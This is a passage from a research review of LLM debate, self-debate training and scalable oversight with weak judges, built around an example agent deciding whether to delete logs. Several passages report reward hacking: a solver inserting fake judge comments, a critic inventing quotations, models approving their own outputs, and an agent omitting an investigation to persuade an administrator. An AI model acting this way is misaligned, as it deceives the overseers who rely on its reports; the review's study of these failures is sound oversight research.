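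On MedQA, iMAD sent about 13.5% of the questions to debate. The debates corrected 7.1% of all answers and made 1.7% wrong that had been right, raising accuracy from 76.6% to 82.0%. On GSM8K, it sent about 22% of the questions to debate, which corrected 16.2% of all answers and made 2.7% wrong, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 84.8%.

In these figures, the starting accuracies are those of ordinary chain of thought, and the debates account for the entire gain. By this accounting, having the agent argue against its own answer helped the system pick questions worth debating but did not make the agent more accurate. The same qualification applies to the 7.2-point gain from self-critique on grade-school mathematics, mentioned earlier, because the 84.8% score with self-critique is the score of the whole system, including its debates.

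The token savings may be somewhat overstated. If 22% of the GSM8K questions went to debates of average length and the rest needed only one chain of thought, the mean would be about 1,240 tokens per question, not counting self-criticism. The published mean is 1,025, which would require the debates iMAD triggered to be shorter than average. Even 1,240 is far below the mean of 3,446 tokens when every question is debated.

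This suggests a precaution for the disk agent that takes little compute. The agent could recommend deleting the logs, argue against that recommendation, and then start a longer debate or ask the administrator if the counterargument contains real doubts. But if the agent fails to raise the investigation, its answer will sound confident and the system will accept it without further checks.

### How close these tests come to self-debate

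Voting and self-correction differ from self-debate, in which a model argues for and against every option. Voting counts answers without requiring arguments against them, and self-correction has an agent reconsider the answer it already has. None of the four experimental studies here tested self-debate, so they can't directly show whether it is more accurate than multi-agent debate.

The nearest comparison is a side experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna. They let a single agent write up to ten times as much as usual, and on MMLU-Hard they told it to consider each option carefully, eliminate wrong answers and check its work. These instructions resemble a self-debate in one response, but they don't ask the agent to argue for every option.

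| Model | One agent considering each option | Tokens | Debate among ten | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7% | 619 | 60.7% | 17,401 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 1,536 | 62.0% | 28,631 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 1,408 | 45.0% | 18,723 |

The single agent did better with all three models, at less than a tenth of the cost. Its advantage might come from going through the options or from having more than four lines to reason in. Debate did better on GSM-Hard, where there were no options to go through and the single agent's prompt only asked for careful, checked work. Qwen scored 43.5% alone and 58.8% when ten agents debated, revised their answers and voted.

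Some evidence also compares self-debate with voting, and it is less encouraging for self-debate. In tests by Han and colleagues, a vote over five answers clearly beat a formula applied to one argument per side, though the formula was in its weaker setting. Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy found that arguing both sides did about as well overall as a single chain of thought. Ferreira and colleagues found that a vote over nine answers beat a single answer by 3 to 8 points on the three question sets where there was room for improvement. The comparison is rough because these studies used different models and questions, but voting looks like the better use of extra calls for short questions with a definite answer.

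The case for self-debate is stronger where voting fails, as in the earlier example where only seven of the agent's 20 chains of thought mentioned the investigation. The agent could collect every different recommendation from the 20 chains, with the reasons given for it, and argue for and against each one. Sampling independent chains would bring up the investigation, and arguing over the recommendations would make sure that the agent took it into account in its final choice. This would take 20 calls for the samples and five more for a self-debate over two options, so a fair test would compare it with a vote among at least 25 chains.

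## Training one model on its own disagreements

Choi and colleagues proved that discussion adds nothing on average when agents only count each other's answers. Training might teach a model to respond to the arguments instead. *Learning from Self-Debate*, from January 2026, introduces Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), which trains a model to do this using pairs of its own solutions to mathematics problems.

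### How the training works

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem with a known answer. A program gives each solution a score of +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
2. The program skips problems on which all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong.
3. It picks two of the solutions, either at random or by taking one with the most common answer and one with the second most common.
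4. The model reads the problem again with both solutions. One appears as its own earlier reply and the other as the reply of another agent. The prompt tells the model to list the conflicts, criticise the faulty steps, defend its earlier answer or concede, and write out a full solution. The model does this up to eight times.
5. The program scores these second responses in the same way, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better responses from both rounds more likely.

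"Better" means better than the group's average. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average score is −0.5. The program subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each right solution counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. When all eight get the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them, so the program skips those problems.

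Suppose the model answers 12 four times, 15 three times and 9 once. Random pairing picks two solutions with the same answer about a third of the time, whereas the other rule always pairs a 12 with a 15. If the right answer is 9, both solutions in that pair are wrong, and the model earns the reward only by rejecting both.

The program randomises the order of the two solutions in these pairs because the most common answer is the most likely to be right. If that answer always came first, the model could do well by picking the first solution without reading either. The order also determines which solution this prompt presents as the model's own, so a fixed order could teach the model to always defend its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that models already tend to stick to answers they can see they gave.

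Despite its name, the method is closer to one round of multi-agent debate between copies of a model than to self-debate. The prompt doesn't assign the model a side to argue, and the model may concede immediately.

### What the critique has to add

*Learning from Self-Debate* extends Choi and colleagues' mathematical model. Besides adding weight to each answer for the agents that chose it, an agent now adds some weight of its own after criticising the solutions. Its expected belief in the right answer then changes like this:

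new belief = old belief + (c − m × old belief) / W

Here m is the total weight the critique adds, c is the part of that weight that goes to the right answer on average, and W is the agent's total weight after the round. The agent's belief in the right answer rises only if the critique favours that answer more strongly than the agent's old belief did.

In the earlier example, each agent started with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and the five agents' answers added 5 more. Suppose the critique also adds 5. If 3 of those go to the right answer, the belief stays at 60%. If 4 do, the term in brackets is 4 − 5 × 0.6 = 1 and W is 15, so the belief rises to about 66.7%.

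Further rounds help less and less because each new round is a smaller share of the accumulated weight. If the term in brackets stays at 1, the next two rounds add 4.0 and 2.9 points. The total gain grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. These shrinking gains, together with the growing correlation between the agents' errors, could explain why accuracy in the experiments usually rose in the first rounds and then fell.

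The researchers used Qwen3-4B-Base to measure whether training improves the critique, since the formula doesn't show this. After ordinary training, agents in a debate corrected 5.3% of answers and changed 3.3% from right to wrong. After SDRL, the figures were 9.4% and 2.2%.

The evidence that the model learned to write better criticism is weaker. Another language model graded its critiques, and their average score for correctness rose only from 0.78 to 0.88 out of 3. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, that score hardly changed (0.46 and 0.47), yet the share of answers that agents corrected rose from 4.7% to 10.7%. The model may have become better at recognising the right solution without becoming much better at explaining what was wrong with the other. That would be consistent with the reward, which depends only on the final answer.

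### Results, and whether the comparison was fair

The researchers compared SDRL with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-8B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks: MATH500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Test | Ordinary training | SDRL, random pairs | SDRL, two most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 52.7% | 54.8% | 56.3% |
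| Vote of 32 (of 4 on MATH500) | 58.0% | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| Vote of five | 54.2% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| The same five agents after one round of debate | 53.6% | 60.0% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, debating made the five agents slightly less accurate than a vote on their first answers, but after SDRL with the two most common answers, it made them 4.9 points more accurate than such a vote. SDRL raised post-debate accuracy by 8.0 points for this model, but by only 4.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.2 for Qwen2.5-3B. The averages give each benchmark the same weight, although each AIME set has only 30 problems. The rise in post-debate accuracy on AIME 2024, from 26.7% to 37.9%, amounts to three or four problems.

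SDRL used more training compute than the baseline. Both methods ran for 200 steps and generated 2,048 solutions per step, eight for each of 256 problems. In each step, SDRL also generated eight responses for each of up to 128 pairs, or up to 1,024 more responses, and it updated the weights more often.

A smaller test with Qwen3-4B-Base partly addresses whether extra compute explains the gains. The researchers stopped SDRL after 125 steps, when it had used slightly less compute than 200 steps of ordinary training. The SDRL model still scored higher after a debate, at 55.8% compared with the baseline's 52.9%. But a vote on the agents' first answers scored 51.8%, one point below the baseline. So extra compute probably doesn't explain the better debating, though it might explain the better first answers. The researchers didn't run this test on the 8-billion-parameter model, whose single answers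 had improved by 3.6 points.

The results also don't show whether debating is worth the extra computation after this training. Five agents that debate for one round write ten answers, so the fair comparison is a vote over at least ten answers, which the paper doesn't report. The vote in the table reached 65.0%, 3.4 points above the debate, but it used 32 samples on three of the benchmarks. On MATH500, a vote over only four samples scored 88.4%, and the debate scored 88.2%.

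Even after SDRL, debate could lower accuracy on easy problems, as it did by 1.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500. In one example, the agents had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. One agent went on to give the coefficient of k, 2, as its final answer, and others adopted this answer after reading its solution. The wrong solutions in this example were initially about three times as long as the right ones, so they made up most of the text the agents read.

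### Training one model on several agents' debates

An alternative is to let several agents debate and train a single model on the results. In *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025), each agent said why its own answer might be wrong, criticised two others, and changed its answer only if it could add a new step of reasoning. The debate ended when all the agents agreed. If they still disagreed after a maximum number of rounds, the majority answer won. One model then trained on the same questions, with a reward of 2 points for matching the debate's answer and up to 1 point for format and brevity.

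The main text defines this reward without using correct answers, but an appendix lists an "answer correctness reward", which leaves some doubt. After one round of training, six models gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K. They also beat a three-agent debate by 2.4 points, although each now answered alone. The gains were less consistent on other benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K. A second round of training added little and often made the models worse.

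These results don't show how much the debates contributed, because Srivastava and colleagues compared the trained models only with the untrained ones and with debate, not with models trained on a plain majority vote. Training on every question scored 4.4 points higher on average than training only on those the agents had debated. The full set was larger, which may explain the difference, but it also included questions on which the agents had agreed from the start, where the debate's answer was a unanimous vote.

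More recent work mostly uses distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of other models, often larger ones. In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a large model debate and kept only the reasoning that led to the known right answer. They prioritized cases where a copy started out wrong and then corrected itself. Smaller models trained on this reasoning improved by 4.8% on average, with gains of 4% to 6% on the kind of task they had trained on and 1% to 3% on others.

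Part of that gain may come from a stronger teacher. On GSM8K, Luo and colleagues report an improvement of 1.62% for their best method and 0.99% for a model that learned from its own solutions, but the two methods differ in both the size of the teacher and the use of debate. A better test would compare the large model's debates with solutions it wrote alone.

*MAD-OPD* (2026) extends distillation to programming and tool use, with two teachers that revise their answers after reading each other's. The prompt states that they don't have to agree. *MADA-RL* (2026) keeps the team of models instead of distilling it, and trains small models as generators, which answer first, and critics, which revise.

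### Do reasoning models already do this?

Kim and colleagues, who found that reasoning models often argue with themselves unprompted, also tested whether this makes the models more accurate. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that occurs with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

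Strengthening the pattern produced more conflict between viewpoints, but it also made the model check its results much more often. Trying a combination, checking it and trying another works well in Countdown, so the extra checking may explain much of the improvement. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that arguing itself helped.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for right answers and correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58%, and conflicts between viewpoints became more common although nothing rewarded them directly. Before this training, the researchers also gave some models examples of reasoning as dialogue and others examples of reasoning in a single voice. After 40 steps, the dialogue version of Qwen had reached 38% and the single-voice version 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores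 were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. Both versions had learned from the same problems with correct answers, so the form of the reasoning seems to matter. But Qwen without any such examples eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

Reflection improves accuracy much less once a model has reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and located every point in a reasoning chain where the model stated a possible answer. Reflection after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged.

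These findings are compatible because Kang and colleagues looked only at what came after the first answer, while Kim and colleagues looked at the whole chain. A model may benefit from considering competing approaches as it works towards an answer, then mostly repeat itself once it has one. For self-debate, this suggests asking for the arguments before the model has settled on an answer.

Reflection may be more useful as training material than as a way to correct answers. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on solutions with six answers than on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. SDRL may have improved single answers in the same way, by showing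 the model several ways to solve the same problem.

A model's doubts about its own reasoning carry some information. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), steps that three reasoning models commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when the comment was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. A model that discarded every step it criticised would discard many correct ones. Acting on doubt also seems harder than expressing it. According to *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), small reasoning models often express uncertainty, but doing so helps larger models much more.

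### When nobody can check the answer

SDRL needs the known answer to score the first solutions, choose which problems to use, and score the second responses. The argument scorers that Freedman and colleagues trained also needed correct labels. When there are no such labels, the obvious substitute is the majority answer among the model's own samples.

Rewarding a model's answers for matching its majority answer can work surprisingly well at first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards given to individual answers were correct. The rewards were more accurate because, when the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly receive no reward.

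But the reward reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer is rewarded, becomes more common in the next samples and then wins the vote by a larger margin. Wrong majorities are much more common on hard questions, where training would be most useful. In one run in *Checking the Checkers*, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the accuracy of the model's samples fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. In the extreme case, according to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the model gives the same answer to every problem.

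Encouraging more varied answers doesn't solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot correct a wrong majority. Asking the model to grade itself has a similar weakness. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes models that learn to approve nearly everything they write, because that raises the reward as easily as writing better responses does.

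Wrong rewards do less damage when their errors are unrelated. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains the successes of majority rewards by examining whether errors across a batch of problems share a component. Errors that push the model in different directions can largely cancel out, while a shared bias adds up. A few correct labels may also prevent collapse. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* covers, labels for 20% of the problems did so when the researchers targeted them, but not when they chose the problems at random.

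SDRL would lose most of its purpose if it rewarded the model for choosing the majority answer. A pair of the two most common answers always includes the majority answer, so the model would earn the reward by siding with it even if the other solution had the better argument.

Another possibility is to train on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Models trained on mathematics with SDRL averaged 73.8% accuracy after a debate on four other sets of questions, compared with 70.7% for models given ordinary training. On one of those sets, HH-RLHF, which consists of preference judgements, the best SDRL model scored 49.5% with a vote and 48.9% after debating. When the models summarised news articles, each round of debate made the summaries less similar to the reference versions, with or without SDRL.

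The disk agent has no answer key either. If most of its chains of thought choose deletion, rewarding the majority answer would make the few that mention the investigation even rarer. The administrator could label selected past cases as right or wrong, which takes time but gives the model an outside check. The agent could also train to convince a judge, but it would then earn the same reward for misleading the judge as for being right.

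## What an outside judge gains from rebuttals

Suppose the administrator makes the final decision about the logs but knows less about the server than the agent does. If developers reward the agent for convincing the administrator, it may not mention the investigation. The developers could add a second copy of the model and reward it whenever the administrator rejects the recommendation, which would give it a reason to look for anything false or missing in the first copy's argument. This incentive argument for debate doesn't apply to self-debate, because a model that writes both sides on request gains nothing from arguing well against deletion and can satisfy the prompt with a weak objection.

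For the argument to work, the reward must shape what the debaters write. This takes training, because a prompt that tells a model to win is only an instruction. The opponent must also be able to find the flaw, and the judge must find the objection easier to check than the original claim. True objections must persuade the judge more often than invented ones. Rebuttals matter only if reading the other side's argument leads the model to objections it would otherwise miss. For example, a model that mentions the investigation whenever it is asked to argue against deletion doesn't need to read the case for deletion first.

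### Four ways to present the same question

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the effect of rebuttals from the effect of hearing both sides. They used 433 hard reading questions about short stories, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters, copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, could read the story, but the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted from the story. In a debate, both sides gave opening speeches at the same time, then read each other's before giving a second.

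Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the wrong answer in half of cases. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from earlier studies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

| What the judge reads | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case for one answer (single consultancy) | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
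| A case for each answer, in separate prompts, with the verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| A case for each answer in one prompt (double consultancy) | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The easier questions are the 66% on which a debater picked the right answer when it could choose its side.

Averaging two verdicts helps when the judge trusts both consultants too much. Suppose the judge assigns the right answer a probability of 80% after reading the case for it, but assigns the wrong answer 60% after reading the case for the wrong answer, leaving 40% for the right one. The second verdict alone would be a mistake. The average for the right answer is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%, so the judge chooses correctly. Putting both cases in one prompt added another three points, presumably because the judge could compare the evidence directly.

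Double consultancy is a self-debate before an outside judge, because with only two candidates, the case for one is also the case against the other. It scored seven points higher than a single consultant, compared with nine points higher for a debate.

Debate added only two more points, or about nine questions out of 433, and even that gain may not have come from rebuttals. The researchers had trained the debaters to beat an opponent and the consultants to persuade the judge alone, so the two groups differed in their training as well as in what they could read. Arnesen and colleagues also trained models for one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply to the other, and judges were just as accurate after these as after two-turn debates. The judge in a one-turn debate reads the same kind of transcript as in double consultancy, so the remaining advantage probably came from training against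 an opponent. Almost all of that advantage was on the harder questions, where debate led by 3.7 points.

One of the transcripts suggests why the replies did so little. The question was why a family in a story was travelling, and the options were missionary work and money. In its second speech, each debater accused the other of misinterpreting a character's words and then repeated its own claim. A judge who can't read the story has no way to tell which debater is right.

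### Training debaters to win

The researchers trained the debaters on debates between copies of the same model. At each turn, the program sampled two versions of a speech for one side, continued the debate from each, and recorded how confident the judge ended up in that side. Training then made the debaters more likely to produce the version that led to higher confidence, which didn't require knowing the right answers.

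During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 points more accurate. The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted their answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy when judging them showed no trend.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted about 70% fewer, though the consultants' figure is very uncertain. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated their first. The debaters' skills also worked on an untuned GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained with. Their win rates with it had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge, compared with only 0.51 for consultants.

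Arnesen and colleagues therefore found some support for the incentive argument, but the benefit came from better evidence rather than refutation. An unsupported claim probably looks worse next to a well-supported one, so having an opponent can improve an argument that never mentions the opponent. But the models tested were small ones from 2024, and stronger models might write replies that a judge can use.

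### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

Quotations give new information to a judge who can't read the source text, but when the judge can already see all the evidence, the arguments have to help it reason. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares these two situations on nine tasks, with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and four models of different strengths judged them.

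When the judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better than when it answered alone. Every judge did best when it could read the article. If the administrator can read the investigation file, doing so will likely help more than any argument about it.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate without debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so its result comes closest to the case of a model using self-debate to improve its own answers.

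Debate did beat consultancy throughout, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They also looked at cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which resembles asking the disk agent for its recommendation and its reasons. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly, but somewhat less accurate when it had chosen correctly.

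Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. Judges did as well after one round as after three, and it didn't matter whether the debaters spoke simultaneously or in turn.

More recent judge models also differ in how debate affects their accuracy. In one setting, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. The gain is barely statistically significant, and the drop just misses significance.

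### One critique of a visible answer

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence about weak judges. It adds mathematics to the code and logic experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge then sees the problem and the solution, and labels the solution right or wrong.

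The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and wrong ones. A judge that approved everything Claude Opus 4.6 wrote would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378. "Defence" means the proposer also argues for its solution, with no critic.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
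|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
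| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count gains in five of eight cases because they compare full debate with the proposer's defence. One critique clearly helped in only four cases when compared with the solution alone. On the maths problems, the proposer's defence lowered the score every time, so part of debate's apparent advantage there comes from undoing the harm done by one-sided advocacy.

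Further speeches after the critique changed the score by between −0.050 and +0.019, and on average made it very slightly worse. Elasky and colleagues conclude that rebuttals add little. But the critic reads the proposer's solution before writing its first message, so the critique, which is the useful part, still responds to something specific. In a self-debate, the case against a candidate can serve the same purpose if the candidate is a full solution that the model reads before arguing. A label such as "option B" gives the model much less to criticise.

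The size of the benefit depends on the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a test on the code problems in which a judge the same size as the debaters replaced the smaller Qwen judge. The score with the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but the score with a critique stayed at about 0.847, so the critique's contribution fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. The remaining gain is encouraging for self-debate because the judge was no weaker than the critic. The smaller judge's result also depended on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt that no longer urged it to be sceptical, it scored 0.746 on the solution alone, which reduced the critique's contribution to about 10 points.

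A second one-sided case did not replace the critique. In a preliminary test on code, two consultants each wrote and defended a solution. The larger Qwen judge's score rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance, and the smaller one's fell from 0.694 to 0.638. The test is weak evidence against self-debate because both consultants could defend the same mistake, whereas the two cases in the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues always supported opposite answers.

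### When the judge doesn't check

Critiques helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem about building a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's code rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and approved the code. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a failing case, n = 3 and s = 3, which the code accepts although the sum can't be below 5. The judge worked this out for itself and rejected the code.

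In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program would fail for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, approved the program after listing in a table of checks a special rule for zero that the program did not contain. A review of transcripts found that this judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, and in 16% to 31% when there was one.

Even the judges that usually checked were heavily influenced by the critic. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right about a code problem and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made more of its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging is rubber-stamping.

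Weak judges who can't assess conflicting arguments may do better when the two sides cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which two consultants work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. With the weakest judge, it did 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

None of this tests the incentive argument, because the critics were untrained and free to agree. One commenter on the post objected that the method was a grader with extra steps and that safety research needs adversarial tests. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the method wasn't adversarial. They had tried having two proposers argue for their own solutions, but dropped the idea because debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge grades each solution only on its quality.

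### Selecting arguments that win

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment made the critics adversarial by prompting them never to concede. To imitate training without the expense, the researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one that did best with the judge. Like training, this method, called best-of-N selection, favours whatever the judge happens to reward. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which still cost about $500.

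Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning switched off, wrote the solutions, critiques and rebuttals, and a smaller Qwen model judged them. The main tests used 28 questions that Sonnet sometimes got right. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding the proposer's rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate worked better than giving the proposer the same number of extra tokens to think.

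If the incentive argument is right, the critiques that are best at winning should also be the most useful. But choosing the most damaging of ten critiques was no better on average than choosing one at random, though the samples were too noisy to reveal a small effect. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped much more than choosing the harshest one. A self-debate could easily do the same by writing several cases against each candidate.

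A critique can convince a judge without being right. In one example, a program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two branches of one point each, the correct answer is 5, but the program's formula gives 6. One critique made an arithmetic error that also gave 6, and the judge remained 59% confident in the program. Another critique wrongly gave the answer as 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. This verdict on the program was right, but the judge reached it using a wrong number, and it had no room to check the calculation because it had to answer in a single word.

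### Training the critic

Training can teach a model new tricks for persuading a judge, while selection can only pick from what the model already writes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge could see everything and stayed fixed during training. In one setup, the model was rewarded for convincing the judge. In the other, a critic with the same weights as the solver earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost.

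Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and then held steady. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

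The critic's reward shaped its behaviour. It was prompted to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. Training can therefore supply the incentive that self-debate lacks, but it is an incentive to win. In trials with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50 to 150 words.

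Training the critic also seems to have been necessary. In preliminary runs with an untrained critic, debate did no better than training against the judge alone. This differs from the Arcadia result, perhaps because a solver in training eventually learns to beat a critic that never changes.

Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from the solver made no difference with the ordinary judge, but helped when they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply, training with this judge produced a solver almost as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and a critique alone.

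This may explain why rebuttals helped Arcadia's judge on two tasks but didn't help the judges of Elasky and colleagues. A critic that must attack every solution will also attack the correct ones, and a judge who can't check the attack needs someone to answer it. False accusations are less common when the critic is free to agree. The judge's own reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because letting Arcadia's judge reason at length on the programming problems changed little once the debate included a critic.

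Self-debate also makes a model argue against correct candidates, so the model will invent some objections. If the administrator can look up whether an investigation is open, the agent's four arguments may be enough. If not, it would be worth having the agent answer each objection before the administrator decides.

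## Model raters: does arguing both sides match human preferences better?

Most of the judges so far had a right answer to find, but a preference judgement may not have one. Suppose the disk agent has drafted two messages recommending that the administrator move the logs, one brief and one detailed. A model must choose the better one, and its accuracy depends on what researchers compare its choice with. Most administrators might prefer the brief message, while a security expert might prefer the detailed one because it mentions the investigation. Anyone can check, however, which message states the size of the disk correctly.

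Benchmarks for model raters use all these standards, sometimes together. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that the labels in RewardBench, a widely used set of response pairs, come from different sources.

Li, Peng and Xu (2026), in *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B as a judge. When it reasoned before its verdict, its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.7% on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 60.1% to 59.6%, on HH-RLHF, where the labels concern helpfulness and harmlessness. The benefits of critiques for judging code and logic may therefore not carry over to preferences, a question that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* leaves to further work.

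### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Suppose 70% of administrators prefer the brief message, and people split 70/30 on every other pair in the test. If the test compares each verdict with the opinion of one randomly chosen administrator, the best possible rater always picks the more popular message and scores 70%. Arguing both sides can't raise that limit. Two randomly chosen administrators agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so a model that scores 65% agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

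If the test uses the majority of three administrators instead, the ceiling rises to 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. It is still below 100% because two or more of the three sometimes prefer the less popular message.

Real annotators can disagree about this much. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues had 20 graduate-level annotators compare pairs of answers. Each pair was shown in both orders, with different people judging each order. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% when one model had written all the answers. The second case is closer to a model choosing among its own drafts.

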